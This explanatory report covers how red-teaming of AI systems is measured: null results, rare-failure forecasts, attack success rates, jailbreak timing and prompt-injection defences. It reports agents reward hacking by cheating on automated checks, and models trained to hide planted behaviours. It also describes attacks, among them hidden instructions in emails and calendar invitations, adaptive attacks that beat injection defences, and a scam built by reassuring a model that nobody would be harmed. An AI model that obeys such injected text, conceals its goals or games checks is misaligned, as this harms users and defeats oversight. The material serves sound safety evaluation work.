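A single red-teaming campaign that finds no failures can be strong evidence that a system is safe if the team is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, even though counting campaigns properly makes such results look almost worthless.

If a red team tested 100 unsafe systems and 100 safe ones, and broke 90 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones, it would fail to break 10 unsafe systems and 90 safe ones. A null result would therefore lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If a second team also broke 90 of the unsafe systems but broke 85 of the safe ones, it would fail to break 10 unsafe systems and 15 safe ones, so a null result would lower the probability only to 40%.

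| Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Chance of danger after a failed attack, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% |

A failed attack is informative only if the same team would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and failed against a safe one. The weak team in the last row rarely breaks anything, so its failure is little evidence of safety. Kaur chose the 90%, 85% and 10% rates as illustrations and did not measure them. Using these rates, Kaur calculates that one null result from the team in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the dangerous harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Five null results from the team in the second row would provide slightly less evidence than one from the team in the top row.

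The starting odds also matter. If there were already good reason to think the system was 90% likely to be unsafe, a null result from the team in the top row would lower that probability only to 50%.

"Safe" needs a definition that some systems can meet. No system has yet withstood AISI's testers, so if "safe" meant "unbreakable", there might be no safe systems to compare. It might be more useful to call a system safe if it withstands a skilled team for 40 hours. A developer could then estimate how often the team breaks acceptable and unacceptable systems in that time.

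### Testing the red team

Few developers know these success rates. The most direct way to estimate the rate against unsafe systems is to give the red team a system known to be unsafe and see whether the team finds the problem. Scientists call this a positive control. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build models suitable for this test but almost never report how often their testers find the problems in them.

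For tests of safeguards, CSET similarly suggests always including an unguarded version of the model for comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer scores at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer to the same question. This comparison shows that a harmful answer was available, and it keeps testers from counting vague replies as successes. It doesn't measure the testers' skill, because an unguarded model has no safeguards for them to get past.

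To measure the red team's skill, the organisers need a weakness that takes some effort to find. They could give the team a copy of the email assistant in which the approval step ignores replies within existing conversations, without mentioning the flaw. If nine out of ten independent campaigns found it, the estimated success rate would be 90%, but with so few campaigns the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. If a system had a 50% chance of being unsafe before testing, and the team's success rate against safe systems was 10%, a null result would lower that chance to about 33% at the 56% rate, compared with 10% at the 90% rate.

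Automated testers are easier to check this way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool, which generated varied texts for the model to continue.

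If the chat-only agent found nothing, a 50% chance of a hidden behaviour would therefore fall to 39% at best, and only if the agent never raises a false alarm. With the best tool, it would fall to 30%. These rates apply to an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and an agent built on a stronger model might do much better.

The results also varied with the flaw. The chat-only agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A red team that does well on one control may therefore do badly on another kind of flaw, including one that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that flaws created by narrow training may be easier to find than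 those that arise on their own. A model that recognises tests could also behave better during them than the control did, which would make a null result weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

The red team's success rate against safe systems is even harder to estimate, since it requires a system everyone agrees is safe. Kaur recommends using a cautious upper limit where no estimate is available. For example, a team might break 90% of unsafe systems, while the developer can say only that it breaks at most half of safe ones. If a system had a 50% chance of being unsafe before testing, and the team finds no failure, that chance still falls to 17% or less.

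### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only whether each prompt produced a failure misses how likely each prompt was to produce one. Two prompts may both be refused even though one had a 1 in 50 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that are unlikely to appear in a small test.

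The researchers first estimate, for each test query, the probability *p* that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour. They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities. Then they plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries they would expect to need to see a score that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers events like record floods, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. By extending the line, the researchers can use a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous query among 10,000 or 90,000 is to produce the behaviour.

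To check the method, the researchers had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to elicit instructions for making that substance. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They then made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with the results from much larger samples.

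The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

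A model could word useful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each response for a telling keyword. The forecasts were closer here, with an average error of about 0.17 in the probability itself. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

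Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Collecting hundreds of responses to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues need fewer responses because they alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct mathematically for the alteration. Their estimates were about as good as those from ordinary sampling, using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so most outside testers couldn't use it on a commercial system.

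The forecasts depend on the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both samples from one pool. They did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Their largest worst-case forecasts also covered fewer than 100,000 queries, while a popular service may receive billions.

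Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

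They also explain how this can happen even when test and real prompts come from the same source. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially dangerous kind. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 will usually contain at least one. If the test set contains none, the line through the highest test scores describes only the ordinary prompts, and extending it gives the wrong answer. The queries in Jones and colleagues' main experiment were probably more uniform, since those for each substance all came from one instruction to one model. That may be why the method worked better there.

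Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in a game where a small model had to keep a password secret. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small compared with leading commercial ones.

### From tested inputs to other inputs

Suppose the email assistant's developer tests 10,000 plain-text emails containing hidden instructions and finds no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the harm rate for emails of this kind is probably below 3 in 10,000. The assistant might still obey every instruction it reads in a calendar invitation, and the test would not show this because it included no invitations. The calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 is a real example of such a gap.

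So the tests set no limit on the harm rate for invitations, and they limit the overall rate only if the developer knows how common invitations are. If invitations make up 2% of what the assistant reads, the overall harm rate could be slightly above 2%, nearly 70 times the bound for plain-text emails. Kaur states the general rule that a clean result places no upper bound on harm in use without an assumption that links the test inputs to the inputs in use. Running more tests does not change this.

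Inputs that mean the same thing can produce very different results. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, was less than 1 in a million, but it rose to 19% for one rewording of that request.

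NIST warned in 2026 that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions. Its guidance separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting. To claim the wider accuracy, a developer has to define that population and explain why the test questions are a fair sample of it.

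Public benchmarks are probably not a fair sample of ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries. This is to be expected because the benchmark prompts were written to resemble attacks. It is unknown whether they resemble real ones, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

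For ordinary use, a developer can make the assumption more credible by drawing test inputs from past use or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This works less well for attacks, because attackers choose their inputs after looking at the system. For example, an attacker who learns that the assistant passed 10,000 tests with plain-text emails has good reason to try a calendar invitation instead.

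## Can red-team results be used as safety scores?

Red-team results can be used to compare two systems if testers attacked both in the same way and judged the responses equally well. They don't work as a general safety score, because an attack success rate also depends on choices the testers make.

Suppose a red team has 50 goals for its attacks on the email assistant, such as getting it to send an invoice to an outside address. If the team achieves ten of them, the attack success rate is 20%. The team could have raised that figure, with no change in how safe the assistant is, by picking easier goals, trying each goal a hundred times instead of once, or counting emails that the assistant drafts but never sends.

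*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to represent comparable quantities. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on an old one. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it represents. A trial would fail this condition if a hospital did not record some of the deaths.

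Most of the examples involve Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023 that is far behind current systems. But the measurement mistakes they illustrate are possible with any model.

### How many attempts did the attacker get?

In one published comparison, a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 against a Llama 2 model, while an older method, GCG, had a rate of 0.31. GCG searches for a string of odd-looking text to add to a harmful request. The researchers ran this search for 500 steps and then collected one response to each request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, including how randomly it does so. The researchers collected eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and software then picked the most promising one for the judge.

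Those extra responses can greatly raise the success rate. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response each time, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The two methods' success rates therefore measure different things, and we can't use them to tell which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produced along the way.

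They also tested how much the settings mattered by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the most random settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave some that had almost never worked a small chance on each attempt, which can add up to a large chance of at least one success over 49 attempts.

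Another study compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, but allowed only one attempt for its baseline of harmful requests with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact. Still, researchers who propose a sophisticated jailbreak should first show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

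Some developers now report the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the security company Gray Swan, based on 1,810 prompt injections from its public competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for the same number of attempts, so this comparison avoids the problem with the 0.89 and 0.31. But the 8.5% covers only 15 attempts, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can send the email assistant a thousand messages.

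### Where did the goals come from?

An attack success rate means little if the requests aren't harmful. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered 31% to 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, and up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well on political requests, but answering them may often have been acceptable.

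A comparison can also be unfair if testers chose the attacks because they worked on one of the systems. If a teacher writes an exam using only questions that Ann got wrong last year, Ben will probably beat her even if he knows no more than she does.

Scores on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts depend partly on which models the prompts were written to beat. On high-risk biology requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. But OpenAI had used attacking models to write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models, so it says low scores for those models are expected. GPT-5.5 Thinking, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 11.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored lower because it was easier to jailbreak, or only because more of the prompts were designed to beat it.

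GPT-6 Astra's high score is still informative, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. But we can't trust the size of the improvement. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI had published as an announcement two days earlier, reported that refusals of cyber jailbreaks had risen from 59% to 91.5% but didn't mention how the company had made the prompts. Someone who read only the announcement would have had no reason to doubt the comparison.

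### Who decides what counts as a success?

A judge can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The table shows how this can happen with 100 attacks on each system.

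| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counted | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counted by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

*The judge is right 80 times out of 100 on each system, but misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B.*

In general, if *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes the judge counts and *f* is the share of failed attacks it counts by mistake, the reported rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Testers who know *t* and *f* can calculate the true rate as *a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). For System A, that is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 0.5. To estimate *t* and *f*, people have to check a sample of responses from each system, since one overall accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough.

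Judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 noticed that two of their judges often labeled one type of safe response from it as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Attacks that add random-looking text may make a model ramble, and some common judges count rambling answers as successful attacks.

Judges can also disagree because they apply different ideas of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

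To see how much this matters, the researchers had eight judges assess identical responses. They used GCG to attack Llama 2 and the newer Llama 3 with the 520 requests in AdvBench. The judges included a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. Depending on the judge and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the classifiers disagreed about which model was safer:

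| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| One of the researchers | 4.2% | 5.0% |

*Share of 520 attacks that each judge counted as successful. The responses were the same in every row.*

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the researcher had marked as harmful, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses as harmful that the researcher had not, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It classifies the response without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous.

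The reversal was not typical. The other six judges scored the two models within a percentage point of each other, and the gap measured with the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance once we allow for the number of comparisons. The human labels are also imperfect, because they came from one researcher, who could not check every claim.

Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as successes. One of the GPT-4o judges scored harm from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as successes, the rate was 4.6%, but it fell to 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

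A very large gap between two attack success rates probably doesn't depend on the judge, whereas a gap of a few points easily could. For example, an attack that edits a model's internal workings to suppress refusals had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's with every judge.

A red team can avoid much of this trouble by choosing goals whose results software can check directly. For the email assistant, the team could set up an outside mailbox and count an attack as successful only if the invoice arrives there. Harmful advice is harder to check this way because someone has to decide whether it would have helped.

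### Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard

If skilled testers eventually break every system, the share of systems they break can't be used to rank them, but the time they need might be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to jailbreak a system for biological misuse, from 10 minutes of an expert's time for the earlier system to more than seven hours for the later one. Testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

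The result also depends on which requests are tested. The UK government announced the 40-fold gain in attack time as a gain "between model generations", which sounds as if it covers safeguards in general. But the institute reports much less progress outside biology, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. If the institute had timed its experts on those other requests, it might have found no gain.

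The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in a more recent test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The difference between these six hours and the earlier seven hours doesn't show that safeguards have weakened, because the two tests involved different kinds of misuse.

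Comparing attack times also requires testers who were equally skilled and well informed in both tests. This is hard to arrange even within one team, because testers learn from each system they break. The same people may need less time on the next one, which would hide some of the improvement in its safeguards. A newly published attack could have the same effect. The times also apply only to experts, and the institute expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours.

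Luck also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak, so "40 times safer" would be a poor summary of two timings. If an expert is as likely to find a jailbreak in one minute as in any other, however long the search has lasted, then one timing for each system and a measured ratio of 42 give a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. Real searches are probably less random than that, and the need for a new attack is separate evidence that the later system was harder to break.

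With automated attacks, developers can count computing time instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one A100 chip, or the equivalent) searching for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimates 200,000 for one part of its automated red-teaming. These figures don't show which model was tested harder, because the second leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient. Much of its internal red-teaming was also done with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which outside attackers would not have. More importantly, both figures measure how much effort OpenAI spent, whereas the UK institute measured how much effort it took to succeed.

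Using the same automated attacker on every system removes differences in the testers' skill. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this for the public ranking described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software combined known jailbreak techniques into many attacks and ran them against four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyber attacks.

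Breaking Grok 4.5 across every area tested cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The software found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Small differences in the method are unlikely to change which pair is harder to break, because the gap is so large.

The ranking assumes an attacker who makes little effort and relies on FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert who could learn from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Expertise helped more against some models than others, so a ranking based on expert attackers might look different. FAR.AI warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety".

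### What to report, and when a score is unnecessary

Before anyone uses red-team results to compare two systems, or two versions of one system, the report should state:

- which versions the testers attacked, and which safeguards were switched on
- what the goals were, who chose them, and whether anyone selected the attacks because they worked on one of the systems
- how many attempts the testers made at each goal, and whether one success was enough
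- what counted as a success, who or what judged it (including any instructions and cutoff), and how often the judge was wrong on each system
- how skilled the testers were, how much time or money they had, and what they could see that an ordinary attacker couldn't.

Many published reports would fail this test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the available records were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. A developer that wants to compare versions later should therefore keep every prompt, response and judgement. Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting results from more than one judge, to see whether the conclusion changes.

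Old scores can be misleading even when a report is complete. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest scores, because its policies, judges and test sets change. Retesting the old version alongside the new one is safer, as OpenAI does for several earlier models.

Much red-teaming doesn't need any of this, because its purpose is to discover problems. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work, which can prove that a failure is possible and reveal risks that nobody had thought of. If a tester discovers that a calendar invitation can make the email assistant forward invoices, the developer can start fixing the flaw without knowing the attack success rate.

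It is a mistake to turn red-team discoveries into a safety score. Suppose testers find 12 problems in one version of the assistant and five in the next. The new version may be safer, or the testers may have had less time, or they may have spent a week on one difficult attack that mattered more than the other 16 problems combined.

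## When is red-teaming a better choice than automated evaluation?

Red-teaming is the better choice when a developer doesn't yet know what failures to look for, or when attackers will change their approach after seeing how the system responds. A benchmark is better when the developer can already describe the failure, expects it to occur often enough to appear in a test of practical size, and wants to remeasure it after every change. Automated red-teaming falls between the two, because the software adapts its attacks but usually works towards goals a person has chosen.

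For the email assistant, a benchmark of 500 scheduling requests would show whether last week's update made it worse at getting dates right, but it would be little help if the developer were about to let the assistant take phone calls.

### Failures that nobody has described yet

It is hard to write test inputs or a scoring rule for a harm that nobody has thought of. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) use this point to argue that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. They say developers can't rely on benchmarks when a model gains a new ability, because benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. The researchers belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024.

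One such ability was persuasion. The team wanted to know whether a scammer could use a leading model to talk people into risky behaviour, so it built such a scam. The testers wrote a prompt in which they said nobody would be harmed and described some persuasion techniques. This was enough to get the model to comply. They then connected the model to speech recognition and realistic voice software so that a person could talk with it.

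The prototype proved that someone could build an automated scammer from a poorly guarded model and readily available tools. Finding out how many people would fall for the scam would take a field test. But the prototype gave Microsoft a specific harm to define and measure, which a standard list of harmful prompts would probably not have done.

New interfaces need red-teaming for a similar reason. The same team tested a model that accepts text and pictures. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. On a text-only benchmark, it would have looked fairly safe. Anyone could have built a benchmark for this weakness by putting old prompts into pictures, but only after testers had found it.

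Sometimes a benchmark exists but doesn't fit the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patient records. A made-up detail that is welcome in a story is dangerous in a medical record, so one safety score can't cover both uses. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, that safety training can push scores on fixed benchmarks towards the maximum while new jailbreaks keep appearing. This may partly explain why red-teaming caught harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed in the six exercises Feffer and colleagues studied.

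### Failures over many turns or between components

Most benchmarks score one response at a time, but some attacks combine steps that each look harmless. In one Microsoft operation, testers first got a system to reveal which internal functions it had. They then used a hidden instruction to make it write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data. A judge given only the first response, a list of function names, would probably not have marked it as a failure.

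Red-teaming can find weaknesses in the software around a model, which tests of the model's answers would miss. Microsoft's testers found that an AI video service used an outdated video-processing component, and that a specially made file could give an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. An ordinary scan for outdated software might have found the problem more cheaply than a red team.

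Long conversations are hard to script because each message depends on the last reply. Microsoft's testers played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who expressed an intention to self-harm, and continued each conversation over many turns. Software can play the user instead, but someone still has to decide what a good reply to a grieving person would be.

Components can also be other AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, defined here as cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared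 with 2% of the others.

A benchmark that tested each agent alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often a team of them cheats. But Vaid didn't use a red team either. The experiments repeated the same situation thousands of times and changed one thing, such as whether a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Someone had to think of testing the agents together, but after that, standard repetition was the right way to measure the effect.

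### Harm that only an expert can recognise

An automated evaluation is only as reliable as the judge that scores the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models work well as judges of simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech. They are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has had to ask specialists. If the email assistant tells a parent how much medicine to give a child, a pharmacist can see that the dose is wrong for the child's weight. A general-purpose judge might approve the reply because it is polite and advises seeing a doctor.

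Experts can eventually stop reading every response if they write down criteria that software can apply. A pharmacist could list the safe dose range for 200 combinations of medicine and body weight, and software could then check the assistant's answers against the list. Microsoft's red team is attempting something similar for responses to distressed users, working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that include examples of acceptable and risky responses. This works best when the experts can state their criteria in advance. It would be much harder to write a rule for whether an unfamiliar laboratory procedure would work.

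### Attacks that a model is too weak to understand

A red team can also save time by skipping tests that depend on abilities the model lacks. Some jailbreaks hide a request in an encoding such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger models can often read such text, but a small one may not be able to, in which case the attack can't work. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the small model "capability constrained" and say that testing it for advanced encoding attacks is likely a waste of resources. Similarly, a model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need a test for that risk.

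Testers can easily check whether this reasoning applies by encoding a harmless sentence and asking the model what it means. They should also record why they left the attack out, because the reason no longer holds once the developer switches to a stronger model. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Developers may therefore need to red-team again after an upgrade, even one that improves every benchmark score.

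Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that a system doesn't need to be state-of-the-art to cause harm. A weak model can still summarise a patient's record wrongly, for example. The exemption covers only attacks and misuse that require an ability the model lacks.

### Fixed tests against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive tests. Most of the 12 defences they attacked failed, and they report figures for three defences against prompt injection. They measured two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with the fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The fixed-attack figure for the third, MetaSecAlign, comes from its developers. They then attacked each defence with software that proposed hidden instructions, scored the results, and modified the most promising instructions.

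| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The fourth column suggests that a defence chosen for the email assistant using only the third column would barely hinder a determined attacker, even though the person choosing it would think the problem nearly solved.

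The researchers also tested four filters that scan text for attacks. The adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacking software had no information about this check, and 95% when it did. This difference is a good reason to tell testers how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues advise.

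These figures are for attackers with a lot of computing power, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on it. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. So the table doesn't mean that 95% of real attacks on such a system would succeed. Many real attackers use simpler methods, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-written jailbreaks spread much more widely on internet forums than machine-optimised ones. If the threat model includes only people who copy attacks from a forum, a fixed set of those attacks may be a reasonable test, as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

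A fixed test is also a cheap way to reject bad defences. If a filter misses half of last year's attacks, its developer doesn't need to pay a red team to break it. But passing the test is weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who have something to gain from trying again.

### People or software as the attacker?

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This compares one search method with the best result from a large crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the software.

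Software did better in another comparison. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. Each method could send the model the same number of queries.

| Method | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| The researchers' automated search | 47 |
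| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 |
| Attacks from fixed templates | 18 |
| Manual red-teaming by experts | 12 |

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break a particular defended system, where a single clever idea can be enough. Wei and colleagues counted different failures in one model, a task that favors persistence and variety. Because they tested only that model and chose the failure categories themselves, the ratio of 47 to 12 may not hold elsewhere. Still, it seems likely that software will usually find more failures per dollar, since it can send thousands of queries in the time an expert spends thinking.

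Human attackers' advantage on difficult targets may also be shrinking. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a December 2025 study with Stanford in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most of the human professionals at penetration testing, at a fraction of the cost. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 69% probably understates what automated attackers can do today.

Large contests remain a good way to find unusual attacks. In a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success, excluding the cost of running the contest. In another contest, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, 464 people tried more than 272,000 prompt injections on 13 models, and each model was vulnerable to at least one.

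A crowd's results are a poor guide to what a small team would find. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. A developer who hired five of them at random would have had about a 22% chance of getting nobody who had succeeded. Some of those who failed may have made only a few attempts, but a developer still shouldn't be reassured when a handful of volunteers fail.

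### How automated red-teaming works

Most automated red-teaming repeats a loop. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, describe a version that would work like this for the email assistant:

1. The attacker, usually a language model, writes an email containing a hidden instruction.
2. Software puts the email in a fresh copy of a test mailbox, and the target, here the assistant, carries out an ordinary task such as summarising the day's messages.
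3. The judge checks whether an invoice has reached the outside address. If it has, the loop stops and saves the email.
4. If not, a critic, which is also a language model, works out what prevented the attack from succeeding.
5. The attacker uses that explanation and the record of earlier attempts to write a new email, and the loop returns to step 2 until it reaches a fixed number of attempts.

Each attempt needs a fresh mailbox because a change left over from one attempt could make the next one succeed or fail. If the loop reaches the limit in step 5 after 20 attempts without success, the developer has learned only that this attacker would need more than 20.

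Kang and colleagues studied who should do steps 4 and 5. Their targets were agents in simulated workplaces, including a telecoms company and a customer database, and the judge looked for actual changes such as an altered record. With one underlying model in all the roles, they compared three arrangements:

| Who explains the failed attack | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
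| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% |
| The target's own session | A separate session | 63.2% |
| The target's own session | The target's own session | 46.2% |

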